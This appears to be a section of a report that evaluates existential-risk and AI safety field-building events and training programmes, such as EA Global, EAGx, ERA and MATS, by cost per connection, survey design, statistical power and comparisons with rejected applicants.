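The second conference was longer and larger. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries met at UNESCO House in Paris for three days. DFKI, a German AI research centre, gives the dates as 24 to 26 February in *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* and describes a workshop that its staff organised with colleagues from Freiburg and Oxford on how people can supervise AI systems effectively. Such a workshop brings together people with a shared problem, so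 it can partly replace an app. Neither Forbes nor DFKI mentions an app, and it is unclear whether the association adopted one.

The conference also published proceedings, which academics can show their employers. AAAI Press, the publishing arm of an association of AI researchers, processed the accepted papers, and the Proceedings of IASEAI Conference list 58 items, dated July 2026. The proceedings may also help attendance, since many universities pay for travel only if a researcher is presenting a paper.

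There is little evidence about policymakers' attendance in 2026. DFKI includes politics among the participants' backgrounds, Forbes calls them all researchers, and neither counts the officials. The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*, a brief summary of a press article, says the United States sent no meaningful delegation. The summary is a weak source, and even if it is right, other governments may have sent people.

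The week before, the association had also approached officials by co-hosting an invitation-only event with AI Safety Connect at a New Delhi hotel on 18 February. The event included a workshop on which AI risks governments should jointly rule out. Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026) puts attendance at around 250 senior people from governments, international organisations, AI companies, civil society and academia. A separate meeting may suit officials better than three days of research papers, but it gives up the mixing of researchers and policymakers that the participant had asked for.

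### After the closing session

Organisers tend to plan follow-up last, and they drop it before anything else when something goes wrong. Catalyst's team meant to survey participants again after six months, run further events and write up the groups' ideas, but the Bay Area went into Covid-19 lockdown about three weeks after the summit and they did none of it. A contractor had also deleted the audio of the talks, so only slides and photographs remained. The organisers still found the summit useful when they later introduced people to each other, because both could say they had attended.

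Zurich's organisers followed up more simply by inviting the visiting organisations to brunch the next morning, while most of their representatives were still in town. The brunch was cheap, and the groups could talk to each other without applicants queuing at their stands.

### What a place costs

EA Global London, in June 2025, was the largest conference in its series so far, with 1,596 people. *A reflection on EA Global London* puts the net cost at around $850 per attendee, which implies a total of about $1.36 million. The organisers do not define "net", which usually means after subtracting income such as ticket sales. They report that attendees used about 98% of the approved travel support, compared with 70 to 75% in the past. Unused grants matter even when the money is returned, because someone else might have used it to attend.

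EAGxAmsterdam cost about €200,000, or €387 for each of its 517 attendees, according to Herbert, who led the organising team. The target had been €520 per attendee. A year earlier, EAGxUtrecht had cost about €223,000, or €586 for each of its 380 attendees. Higher attendance accounts for roughly €155 of the €199 fall in cost per attendee, because €223,000 spread over 517 people would have been about €431 each. The smaller total bill accounts for the rest.

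Herbert recommends professional marketing to other organisers because applications rose from 570 to 906 after his team hired agencies. When a reader asked how he knew that marketing was the cause, he estimated that it explained 30 to 35% of the increase, though perhaps anywhere from 20 to 50%. Instagram advertisements collected contact details from 709 people, but the team could not match them to applications. Some people may also have applied because Amsterdam is better known than Utrecht.

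Filling a venue lowers the cost per attendee, but crowding can make the event worse. More people came to EAGxAmsterdam than the organisers had expected, and the areas for one-to-one meetings were too loud for a proper conversation. Attendees still reported about ten new connections each, the same as in Utrecht, so the noise did not visibly reduce the number. It may have made the conversations shorter or less useful, which the number of connections would not show.

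These figures are hard to compare because organisers count different costs. Venue and catering took about 70% of Amsterdam's budget and contractors about 23%. That left around €14,000 for everything else, including €4,176 for advertising, so any travel grants in the budget must have been small. The *EAGxAustralasia 2025 retrospective* excludes travel support from its cost per attendee. EAGxCambridge cost about £43 per reported connection excluding the core organisers' pay and £53 including it.

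Volunteer labour can make an event look cheaper than it is. Catalyst spent roughly $30,000, or about $300 per participant, including about $100 on food and drink. Its six organisers also worked a total of 350 to 500 hours without pay. Paying them $30 an hour would have added $105 to $150 per participant.

### From cost per attendee to cost per connection

EAGxAmsterdam cost €387 per attendee, or about €39 for each of the ten new connections that attendees reported. This assumes that all 517 attendees made as many connections as the 159 (31%) who answered the survey.

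If respondents made *m* connections each and everyone else made *n*, the average is *rm* + (1 − *r*)*n*, where *r* is the share who responded. With *r* at 0.31, *m* at ten and *n* at five, attendees made about 6.5 connections each and the cost per connection rises to €59. If the others made none, it is €126. Herbert suspects that people who came through advertisements were less involved in the movement and less likely to fill in the survey, which suggests that *n* is below ten. But *n* could also be above ten, because people who made many connections might have been too busy contacting them to fill in the survey. If non-respondents made twelve connections each, the cost would be €34.

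The €387 also leaves out much of what attendees gave up to be there. Suppose each attendee paid €150 for travel and a bed, and spent 24 hours of the weekend that they could have used for something worth €20 an hour. The table shows the cost per connection under each assumption.

| Costs counted per attendee | Everyone made 10 connections | Non-respondents made 5 | Non-respondents made none |
|---|---|---|---|
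| Organisers' cost, €387 | €39 | €59 | €126 |
| With travel and a bed, €537 | €54 | €82 | €175 |
| With time as well, €1,017 | €102 | €156 | €331 |

The highest figure is more than eight times the lowest, though both are for the same conference. A funder can reasonably use the first row if it only wants to know what its own money bought, but judging whether the weekend was worth everybody's effort requires the last row. If Herbert's €387 is net of ticket sales, the last row should also include the roughly €120 that each attendee paid for a ticket.

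Two attendees who meet may both report the connection, so it may be counted twice. If all the new connections in Amsterdam were mutual, ten each would mean about 2,585 pairs, and the organisers would have paid €77 per pair. The definition of a connection affects the cost as much. From their survey, EAGxCambridge's organisers estimated 4,200 connections when they counted anyone an attendee would now feel comfortable asking for a favour, but 1,700 when they counted contacts who might speed up the attendee's path to useful work. The stricter definition raises the cost per connection from £53 to about £131.

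Attributing a conference's whole cost to the connections it produces can also make it look too expensive, because it may have other benefits. At EAGxAmsterdam, 57 people signed pledges to give part of their income to charity. Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge, estimated that they would give about $2.9 million over their lifetimes, including $436,000 that they would not have given otherwise. The smaller sum is about twice the cost of the conference. But these figures are forecasts by an organisation that promotes the pledge, and the money may go to causes unrelated to existential risk.

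EA Global London's organisers received 523 survey responses, but their post does not give the number of connections made. If attendees made eight or nine connections each, the average over the series' history, the cost of $850 a head would come to about $100 per connection. Amsterdam's €39 per connection was not necessarily much better value, because London's costs may include travel grants that Amsterdam's do not, and an hour with the head of a research group may be worth several with fellow students. The London team thinks that more than 10,000 meetings probably took place that weekend, or at least twelve per attendee if each involved two people, but a scheduled meeting may not have produced a lasting contact.

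## Do people act differently after attending?

By August 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism had run 24 EA Global conferences. Apart from the headcount, the figures in its anniversary review, *10 Years of EA Global*, come from attendees' reports to the organisers about their own experience. Finding out whether attendees behaved differently afterwards requires comparing them with people who did not attend.

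### What attendees report

The series has had a headcount of over 18,000 since 2018, but it has probably reached fewer people than that because some attend more than once. One staff member who contributed memories to the review had been to ten EA Globals in person. If the total counts every visit and the average attendee came twice, 18,000 visits would mean 9,000 people.

Satisfaction scores are useful for comparing one year's event with the next if the same sorts of people answer. *A reflection on EA Global London* reports that about a third of attendees at the 2025 conference filled in the survey. If a third answered throughout the series and the rest would have given a 7, the true average would be about 7.5 instead of 8.6. That is still a good score, so non-response is a minor problem for this figure.

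Non-response matters more for the count of connections. If a third of attendees answered, they reported only about 50,000 of the 155,000 connections, and the centre extrapolated the rest. Many connections may also fade quickly, since the centre's events team says attendees often don't remember their conversations when it contacts them again after three to six months.

On average, attendees rated the conference at five to six times the value of their best alternative, but very different conferences could produce that average. It would be 5.9 if every attendee rated the weekend at 5.9 times the alternative. It would also be 5.9 if one attendee in ten thought the weekend was worth 50 times the alternative and the other nine thought it was worth the same as the alternative. In the second case, nearly all the benefit goes to a tenth of the attendees, and an organiser who could identify them in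 advance could run a much smaller event.

The review also includes stories that trace a change to a particular moment. Angelina Li volunteered at EA Global in Boston in 2017, and the events director, Amy Labenz, noted that she had done well. Five years later, Labenz asked her to consider joining the team. Li thinks she would not have her current job at the centre if she had not volunteered. Her account is more informative than a rating because it describes the link between the event and the job. But the centre's own staff wrote these stories for an anniversary, and people who volunteered and never heard back had no reason to contribute.

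Giving pledges are easier to count, but Herbert reports that 31 of the 57 made at EAGxAmsterdam were only trial pledges. Some people may also have decided to sign before the conference and waited until then to do it.

### A survey with a comparison group

The organisers of EAGxAustralia 2023, held in Melbourne that September, tried to avoid these problems by asking people about their recent behaviour and not about the conference. They put the same questions to attendees and non-attendees, once around the time of the event and again about six months later. There were 21 questions, which covered:

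- how many effective altruism events people had attended in the past six months, how many people in the movement they knew well enough to ask a favour, and how much they had donated to its causes;
- how important the movement's principles were to the way they lived, and what their current plans were for improving the world;
- how much priority the movement should give to each of eight causes, including AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear security;
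- when they had last done each of eight things, such as reading an article on the movement's forum, volunteering, or applying for a job at one of its organisations.

The organisers invited everyone accepted to the conference, about 300 people, to take two surveys. They closed the first on the evening before the conference so that nothing at the event could affect the answers. They recruited non-attendees from a mailing list, Facebook groups and personal contacts, and also wrote to people who had been accepted but did not come. Everyone who finished both surveys received a specially designed sticker and could direct a donation of 50 Australian dollars to a charity.

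| | Attendees | Non-attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the first survey | 65 (23%) | 69 (about 5%) |
| Completed both surveys | 38 (14%) | 40 (about 3%) |
| Dropped out between the two | 41.5% | 42% |

The analysis used a method called difference-in-differences. If A₀ and A₁ are the attendees' averages before and after the conference, and C₀ and C₁ are the comparison group's, the estimated effect is (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀). The groups can start at different levels, but the method is valid only if they would have changed by the same amount without the conference.

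Attendees and non-attendees already differed widely at the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for non-attendees, and had 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9. Non-attendees had donated almost three times as much. The organisers suspect that the comparison group included more established professionals, who have more money and less free time, but they had not asked about age.

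Six months later, almost nothing had changed in either group. Of the 20 numerical measures, only donations showed a statistically significant effect. Attendees gave 43 Australian dollars more than before and non-attendees gave 1,263 less, a difference of 1,306 dollars (p = 0.004). The organisers did not believe this result, with good reason. The Australian tax year ends in June, so someone who gives once a year in June would report a large gift in the first survey and nothing in the second. When the organisers removed the three largest donors from the comparison group, the difference fell to 341 dollars and was no longer significant. Testing 20 measures also makes flukes more likely. If the tests were independent and the conference had no effect, there would be about an 8% chance of at least one p-value of 0.004 or lower.

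### How much the null result can bear

The survey was small, with 38 people in one group and 40 in the other. One reader of the results calculated that it had about a 23% chance of detecting a real shift of 0.2 points on one of its scales. A shift of that size could mean that a fifth of attendees moved up one step, for example from having last volunteered over a month ago to having done so within the month. The chance of detecting a real effect is called statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%, which would take around 200 people in each group here.

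The organisers say they can nonetheless rule out effects larger than about 20% on most measures. For events attended, 20% would be roughly one extra event in six months. The survey is therefore fair evidence against a large effect on the average attendee, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

Another reader argued that the survey would have found no effect even if the conference had a large one. Most people who go to an EAGx are already involved in the movement. In a community that is not growing, people at a high point of involvement will on average become less involved, and they are also the most likely to attend. If the conference prevented that decline, the survey would show no change. One of the organisers replied that a strong boost should still make people more involved in the six months after a conference than in the six months before it, when any boost from the previous year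 would have worn off. That is right if the boost fades within months. If it lasts for years, people who had attended before would show it in both surveys.

Looking at first-time attendees separately could help to settle this, since they have had no boost from an earlier conference. The organisers considered asking people whether it was their first time but decided not to, because newcomers are often getting more involved anyway. One reader said her first EAGx led her towards a career in movement-building, while her second in-person conference was enjoyable but affected her career much less.

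The survey may also have missed changes in what people work on, since someone who is already as involved as possible can still change jobs. One reader had been donating half his income, helping to run a local group and volunteering at conferences. He then left a job he had chosen so that he could donate more, and now leads a biosecurity team. He thinks he does far more good than before, and would probably refuse to go back even if he could give five times as much. He would have scored near the top both before and after the move on a scale of how often he reads the forum or meets other effective altruists. The survey did ask an open question about plans, but the organisers found no consistent pattern in the answers.

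The events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism welcomed the study and admitted that it had published too little of its own evaluation, but it did not expect to change its view of how conferences work. It mainly wants attendees to change their plans in concrete ways, such as finding a new job or collaborator, and it believes that much of the value comes from a few cases. It found the lack of change in donations and friendships interesting because it wants to increase both.

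The organisers of the Australian conference raised the same possibility in their write-up. It is plausible, since one person who moves into an important job may matter more than a hundred who read another book. But it would explain away almost any disappointing survey, so anyone who relies on it needs a way to find the few cases and check them.

### One attendee in fifty

The EAGxAustralia surveys could miss a large effect on a few attendees. Suppose the conference caused one attendee in fifty to move into work on existential risk and had no effect on anyone else. That would be six of the roughly 300 people accepted. If those six were as likely as anyone else to answer both surveys, there is a 46% chance (0.98³⁸) that none of them was among the 38 respondents. If one of them did answer, and moved from the bottom to the top of a six-point scale, the attendees' average would rise by 0.13 points,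 which is less than the 0.2-point shift that the surveys would usually miss.

A survey of a few hundred people would do little better. Suppose 300 attendees and 300 similar non-attendees all answer, and that the conference raises the share who move into the field within two years from 5% to 7%. On average, 15 non-attendees and 21 attendees would make the move, six of them because of the conference. But even if the conference had no effect, the two groups would differ by six or more over a quarter of the time. The survey would therefore have less than a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant effect.

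The number of people needed in each group, *n*, depends on *p*₀, the share who would make the change anyway, and *p*₁, the share who make it after attending. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, it is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

In every row of the table below, the conference changes the plans of one attendee in fifty.

| Change counted (invented rates) | Without the conference | With it | People needed in each group |
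|---|---|---|---|
| Any change of job | 20% | 22% | about 6,500 |
| A move into any work on existential risk | 5% | 7% | about 2,200 |
| A move from another field into one named specialism | 0.5% | 2.5% | about 600 |

An evaluator can therefore save a lot of work by counting something that rarely happens without the event. But a narrow measure leaves out people whose plans changed in other ways. If only half of those six people moved into the named specialism, the evaluator would again need a much larger sample.

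Organisers could deal with the differences between attendees and non-attendees by drawing lots for places. The Australian organisers suggested that a larger conference could take about 60 borderline applicants, admit half of them at random and pay both halves to answer a survey six months later. One conference would be far too small to detect a change in one person in fifty, but 20 conferences would supply 1,200 people, enough for the last row of the table. That is feasible, since the Centre for Effective Altruism advertised 15 conferences for the last months of 2025 alone. Because some 40% of the Australian respondents dropped out, it would be better to look up people's jobs in public profiles than to send questionnaires. The evaluators would also have to wait longer than six months, since Li's job offer came after five years.

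Borderline applicants may not be the ones who benefit most, though. A molecular biologist who had attended the Australian conference pointed out that the most committed people are never on the borderline. A better experiment would be to accept 30 people too many and then exclude 30 at random, but those excluded might include speakers and volunteers. Rejection can also push people away from the movement. If it does, the people who lost the draw will do worse than if there had been no conference, and the comparison will make the conference look better than it is.

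As an alternative, the organisers would prefer to follow people who were offered a place but could not attend. One Australian conference had too few such people, but several years of EA Global and EAGx might supply enough. Evaluators would need to know why people stayed away, because someone who cancelled to start a new job has already changed her career. They could also ask people who now hold important posts, and their friends, what led them to those posts. That would find rare cases with little effort, but the evaluators would still have to judge what each person would have done otherwise.

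### The meeting that a hurricane cancelled

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the cancellation as a natural experiment. The association had already published the programme, so they could identify the people who would have taken part and follow what they wrote afterwards.

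They compared the association's meetings from 2009 to 2012 with the Midwest Political Science Association's very similar annual conferences, held every April. Their data covered 17,467 academics. They searched databases, rather than surveying people, for papers that two participants in the same meeting had later written together. To leave time for new work, they excluded working papers from the first year after each meeting and journal articles from roughly the first two and a half years. They also excluded pairs who had presented a joint paper at the meeting.

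On average, 15.6% of participants later wrote something with another participant. The cancellation lowered that by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%, with an uncertainty range of about 0.7 to 4.1 points. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports that the participants should have produced 624 joint papers but published only 548. The missing 76 are actually pairs of co-authors, and a paper by three people contains three pairs, so the number of lost papers may be smaller.

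The loss occurred among pairs from different institutions, with no clear effect on colleagues at the same institution. It was largest among people working on the same theme. Being in the same session made no detectable difference, perhaps because people in a session mostly sit and listen.

Campos and colleagues found no detectable change in how much participants published overall, but the meeting seems to have improved their choice of co-authors. People who missed the meeting may have written with someone else instead, although that pattern in the estimates could be chance. Those co-authors may have been less suitable, since joint articles by people on the cancelled programme appeared in journals ranked about five places lower, out of 149, than joint articles by people whose conference went ahead.

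This is good evidence for the academic conferences in Cambridge and Stanford, which also bring together researchers from different institutions, though the effect there could be larger or smaller. Specialists in a small field may already know everyone they would want to write with, which would reduce the effect, but a food scientist and a biologist who both study catastrophes have few other occasions to meet. The result about themes suggests that people mostly find partners who already work on similar subjects, which is discouraging for organisers who hope to mix disciplines.

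### Ninety minutes in a random room

Organisers can also use a conference to test which people should meet. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) studied this at Harvard Medical School in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. Search costs are the time and trouble of finding a good collaborator. The school was offering $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging, and anyone who wanted to apply had to send someone to an information evening.

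The 402 participants came on one of three nights in early 2012. After a half-hour introduction, they spent 90 minutes in one of four randomly assigned rooms. Everyone had a poster about a medical problem. Half the people in each room stood by their posters while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards all participants received a booklet with everybody's posters and contact details, so people in different rooms had missed only the conversation and could still find each other.

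Among pairs who came on the same night, 0.28% of those in the same room applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of those in different rooms, an increase of 75%. The percentages are tiny because most possible pairs in any crowd never work together. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, when about 11 would have been expected without the effect, and eight extra pairs is a small basis for a conclusion. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4% to 112% for the increase, but in their simplest model the result is significant only at the 10% level, so that model's 95% interval would just include zero.

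The effect came almost entirely from people in the same clinical area, which fits the result about themes in political science. Reviewers did not score applications from people who had been in the same room higher than the others. The 402 participants spent 90 minutes each, or about 600 hours in total, which is 75 hours for every extra pair. The researchers say they do not know whether such events make scientists more productive.

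The experiment applies best to closed workshops on existential risk where a funder is ready to support new projects. The participants all belonged to Harvard or its hospitals and could apply for a grant with a deadline five weeks later. A little-known researcher who meets a possible partner at a conference may have no grant to apply for, and the two may live on different continents. But without the conference, she would also have been less likely to find that partner than the Harvard researchers, who could look each other up in an online directory.

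### From co-authors to careers

Many people at community conferences on existential risk want a job, but neither experiment measured whether a meeting helps someone change careers. The closest evidence comes from the hurricane, when the political scientists' association cancelled the first-round job interviews along with its meeting. According to Campos and colleagues, the share of candidates who found an academic post that year was the same as in the years before and after, with slightly fewer faculty jobs and more temporary research posts. The universities presumably still had vacancies and filled them in other ways.

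If the existential risk field works the same way, a conference that introduces a candidate to an employer may affect who gets the job without adding anyone to the field. The benefit would be how much better the person hired is than the runner-up, which can be a lot for a senior post that few people could fill and almost nothing for a junior one with dozens of good applicants. Introducing co-authors is different, because writing with one person does not usually stop someone from writing with another.

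But the political scientists had trained for years and were going to apply for academic jobs whether or not the meeting took place. If a conversation at a conference leads a physicist who has never thought of working on AI safety to apply for a job in it, the field may gain someone it would not otherwise have had. The hurricane study cannot show how often that happens.

Organisers could find out more without turning anyone away by copying the Harvard design. They could assign attendees to discussion groups at random, with a few employers and funders in each, and check two years later whether people were more likely to work for or receive money from someone in their own group. The comparison would miss any benefit that everyone at the conference shared, such as encouragement from the talks. It would also need many groups across several conferences, because hires are as rare as joint grant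 applications.

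## What do fellowships and courses add to a conference?

A physicist who leaves a conference wanting to work on AI safety still has no work in the field to show an employer. In two days she can learn what the open problems are and meet people who work on them, but neither she nor they can find out whether she would be good at the research. A fellowship gives her weeks of supervised research. If it goes well, she finishes with a piece of work and a supervisor who can vouch for her, having seen how she copes when a project goes wrong.

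Much of a supervisor's early help is with choosing a question. Preventing engineered pandemics is far too large a subject for one summer. According to CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022*, two fellows in Cambridge that year examined the existing guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is a narrower subject. Someone could misuse synthetic DNA to bring back an eradicated virus such as smallpox. With a question of that size, a fellow can tell what to read, which method to use and when the work is done. A supervisor can also object to the method in the second week, while the fellow can still change it. A researcher who presents at a conference may hear the same objection after months of work.

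### Eight weeks in Cambridge

The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) began in 2021 as the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative and expected to have supported more than 60 fellows by the end of summer 2023. Its funding from Open Philanthropy totalled about $1.75 million by December 2023, according to EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance*. That is up to $29,000 per fellow, compared with $850 per attendee at EA Global London, though some of the money may have been for later years.

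The 2023 fellowship was paid and ran from 3 July to 25 August. ERA invited all aspiring researchers to apply, including undergraduates. ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* reports 631 applications from 556 people, nearly half of them for projects on AI. The team interviewed 80 applicants and gave the written application more weight than the interview, in a ratio of five to three. It had planned about 20 places but accepted 31 people, some of whom worked remotely.

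ERA asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form, but the 17 fellows who answered a survey spent 6.8 hours on average. If all 556 applicants took that long, they spent about 3,800 hours in total, or roughly 120 hours per place. The organisers wished they had marked every applicant's answer to one question before moving on to the next, because an assessor who likes someone's first answer may mark the second more generously. They decided not to ask what applicants would do if rejected, since the question would reward people for appearing to have no alternatives. But they recognised that giving places to people without other good options might increase the fellowship's effect.

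Each ERA fellow had an outside mentor who knew the subject and a research manager on ERA's staff who kept the project moving. *Best Practices for early-career Research Management* (Räuker and Futerman, 2023) describes the manager's work. Before the fellowship, the manager and fellow spent one to three hours working out how the research might reduce a risk. This made it easier to see which assumption had failed if the project later had to change course. They then met for an hour each week to discuss obstacles and agree on the next week's goals. Setting weekly goals exposed overly optimistic plans early, such as one that relied on code that turned out not to exist. Meetings, preparation, comments on drafts and informal conversations add up to about 15 to 43 hours of a manager's time per fellow, in addition to the mentor's time.

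Fellows praised the managers for being available and giving quick feedback, and some valued informal chats with them most. Most fellows found their mentors considerably more useful than the managers for the research itself. Some thought the managers were too junior, and one felt their manager was not very invested in the project. Räuker and Futerman add that some fellows did not answer the survey, and that more critical fellows may have been less inclined to answer.

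The fellowship also included events like those at a small conference. It opened with a two-day workshop on the field's main ideas, and ERA counts 34 speaker events over the eight weeks. Rose Gottemoeller and Paul Edwards, both familiar from Stanford, gave talks. Fellows rated the knowledge they gained at 8.4 out of 10 and the events at 7.7. Fellows complained mostly about late notice, and one gave the events 9 for quality and 2 for organisation.

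The fellows rated their gain in research skills at only 7.1, which is awkward because research skills are the main reason to spend eight weeks on a fellowship. Talks can pass on knowledge much more cheaply, and many of ERA's talks were online, so outsiders could have joined at almost no cost. The organisers admit that they offered too little training in methods, which they found hard to arrange because a project on the theory of AI agents and one on treaties need different skills. They had also planned to introduce fellows to other researchers in the later weeks, but few of these events took place, partly because it was August and partly because the fellows wanted to get on with their projects.

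Some projects led to publications or further work. One 2023 fellow co-wrote a report on the United Nations' possible role in governing AI. A master's student in an earlier cohort wrote a series of posts on nuclear risk. Staff from CSER and ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, then invited her to join a project. She thought the invitation would have been very unlikely without the fellowship. Another fellow, who had studied protest movements, was unsure whether he would stay in the field. ERA published six such stories and warned that they were not representative. It later narrowed the fellowship to AI.

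### From Stanford's classes to MATS

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) combined the different kinds of training. An undergraduate could take the class on human extinction, join a reading group on AI or biosecurity, and spend ten weeks of the summer on a mentored research project. The conferences introduced students to researchers from elsewhere. Founders Pledge reports that the Future of Humanity Institute's researchers co-hosted the summer programme, and that past projects included a study of the nuclear hotline and forecasts of how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. Founders Pledge recommended the initiative to donors but warned that its effect would be slow and hard to measure. A student might wait many years for a job in which she could reduce a risk, and by then much else would have shaped her career. In 2025 SERI still offered a ten-week fellowship, but only to Stanford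 students.

The MATS programme started at Stanford too. The EA Forum's page on the initiative lists an April 2022 announcement for the "SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program" (ML is machine learning) by Ryan Kidd, now co-executive director of MATS. The programme later dropped Stanford's initials, and MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. It trains people only in AI safety and related work such as policy and security, and it has become much larger than the fellowships in Stanford and Cambridge. It had 446 alumni by January 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. For the summer of 2026, MATS offered 12 weeks of mentoring in Berkeley or London, with housing, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing.

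BlueDot Impact reaches far more people with much less supervision. It runs online courses in which groups of students study AI safety, either in one intensive week or part-time. BlueDot puts the total work at 25 to 40 hours and says it has more than 10,000 alumni.

### What the alumni figures count

Both organisations publish the share of alumni who go on to relevant jobs, but these figures cover different groups and count different things.

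| Figure | People covered | Response rate | What counts | Time since the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 80% | Alumni who finished before 2025 | Unknown | Working directly in AI safety or security | At least a year |
| MATS survey, late 2025 | 123 respondents | Unknown | Several outcomes, including work at an AI safety organisation | From very little to several years |
| BlueDot, 36% | All 342 participants in its 2022 course | Online profiles for everyone, plus a survey | Roughly full-time work on AI safety | About two years |
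| BlueDot, 25% | Graduates, number unpublished | Unpublished | "Impactful roles", undefined | Six months |

MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer its late-2025 survey. If it wrote to all 446 alumni, 28% replied, though it may have had fewer alumni at the time. MATS summarises the share working for AI safety organisations as 50 to 80% or more, depending on the cohort, but the figures in its table range from 83 to 100% and average about 95% across the 106 people covered. The table also lists about 81% as working at leading AI companies, so either the two categories overlap heavily or there is a mistake. Neither the summary nor the table is a good basis for a precise claim.

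The survey is more useful for understanding how the programme helps. When asked what had made a difference, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Skill was the most common answer, but the other three together were named more than twice as often. Employers may therefore be responding as much to evidence of a fellow's ability as to what the fellow learned.

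BlueDot's older figure is easier to check. BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates that 18 of the 342 participants already worked on AI safety when they joined, and that 123 did by 2024. BlueDot surveyed participants and looked everyone up online, although an online profile can miss a recent job change. BlueDot estimated that 20 of the additional 105 would not be working on AI safety without the course, and that the course had helped the other 85 find good opportunities sooner or do better work.

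The 25% figure is much harder to interpret. A quarter of 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, yet BlueDot says on the same page that only a few thousand people in the world are working to make AI go well. It is more likely that "impactful" covers a wider range of jobs, or that the 25% refers to a smaller group than all alumni, but much of the field may have taken a BlueDot course.

### One employment rate, several effects

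Comparing fellows with applicants who only just missed a place gives a better estimate of a fellowship's effect than comparing them with all rejected applicants, because the near-misses resemble the fellows much more closely than the other rejected applicants do. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and two years later 80 of the 100 fellows work in AI safety, as do 100 of the 900 rejected applicants, or 11%. Comparing these two groups would suggest that the fellowship raised the rate by 69 percentage points. But if 60 of those 100 rejected applicants were among the 100 who had only just missed a place, the rate among near-misses would be 60%, which would suggest an effect of only 20 points.

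The table shows how the result changes with what the narrowly rejected applicants do. Every row assumes an invented cost of $40,000 per place and has 80% of the fellows working in AI safety.

| Near-misses working in AI safety | Fellows in the field because of the programme | Cost for each of them | Cost if equally good people would have filled half of those jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | $80,000 | $160,000 |
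| 60% | 20 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 75% | 5 | $800,000 | $1.6 million |

The last column matters because a fellow who gets a job may only have displaced an equally good candidate. The same is true of someone who gets a job through an introduction to an employer at a conference.

A programme can also help people who would have entered the field anyway, by getting them there sooner. Kidd says the main aim of MATS is to move people into AI safety as fast as possible. If the near-misses in the bottom row entered the field six months later than the fellows, the fellowship would have added more than 37 years of work by starting 75 people early, but the employment rate after two years would not reflect that gain.

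Some evidence suggests that fellowships mostly admit people who are already committed. In 2022, organisers of summer fellowships at Stanford, in Cambridge and in Switzerland asked their fellows the same questions. At the start, fellows estimated on average that they had about an 80% chance of spending at least five years working on existential risk, and this estimate did not measurably rise over the summer. However, the organisers could match first and last answers for only 25 of the 78 fellows, and an estimate of 80% has little room to rise. In Switzerland, where the organisers deliberately chose some people who knew less about the subject, commitment started lower and changed more, but several fellows became less committed. The organiser of a Chicago programme with mostly new people reported a dramatic increase in how important participants thought the work was. Selecting committed people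 therefore gives a programme a better employment rate, but may leave it less room to influence them.

In MATS's 2024 alumni report, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that determined might well have found another way into the field. But Kidd has said that when MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, many of those it rejected were very capable researchers or engineers who could find nothing better. If he is right, applicants who narrowly miss a place do badly and the programme's effect is large, although he can only have heard from some of those rejected.

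### Following the people who missed a place

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist, checked what 17 training programmes had published, including ERA, MATS and BlueDot. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. She proposes comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the admission cutoff (a regression discontinuity design). The programmes already hold application scores, and evaluators could use public profiles to see who works in AI safety, provided the programmes had a legal basis for using the data.

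The comparison works only if people just above and just below the admission line are much alike. MATS's data partly support this. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and it made about 120 offers. MATS (2026), which analysed selection in several cohorts, found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a coding test helped to predict who got in but not how well they did. These results understate how informative applications are, because MATS had ratings only for the people it selected. Applicants who scored very badly might also have done badly in the programme. But small differences in score close to the line probably predict little about how well people would do.

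The MATS summer cohort also had 63 people on its waiting list, and those who never received an offer would make a natural comparison group. Two cohorts might be enough to detect a large effect. If 80% of fellows and 60% of the comparison group worked in the field, an evaluator would need about 80 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the comparison group's rate were 75%, the evaluator would need about 1,100 people in each group, and programmes would have to combine their data.

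Comparing accepted applicants with those who narrowly missed a place is difficult in practice. MATS's mentors each rank their own applicants, so there is no single cutoff. Near-misses also apply elsewhere. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a researcher who had already completed two other AI safety fellowships, one of them MATS. If many people rejected by one programme join another, the comparison measures how much better the first is than the second, and is weak evidence of whether either works. Organisers of a student fellowship in effective altruism had a similar difficulty when they looked at the people they had rejected, because those who became involved had later reapplied and completed the fellowship.

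A staff member at ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, raised the same problem as the biologist who had attended the Australian conference. The staff member said that the best three people in a group of 15 may account for most of the good a programme does, and that they are never near the admission cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without the programme. That is plausible for finding a job, but less so for work that depends on meeting a particular mentor or co-founder. Her design is better suited to deciding whether to fund ten more places than to deciding whether the programme should exist.

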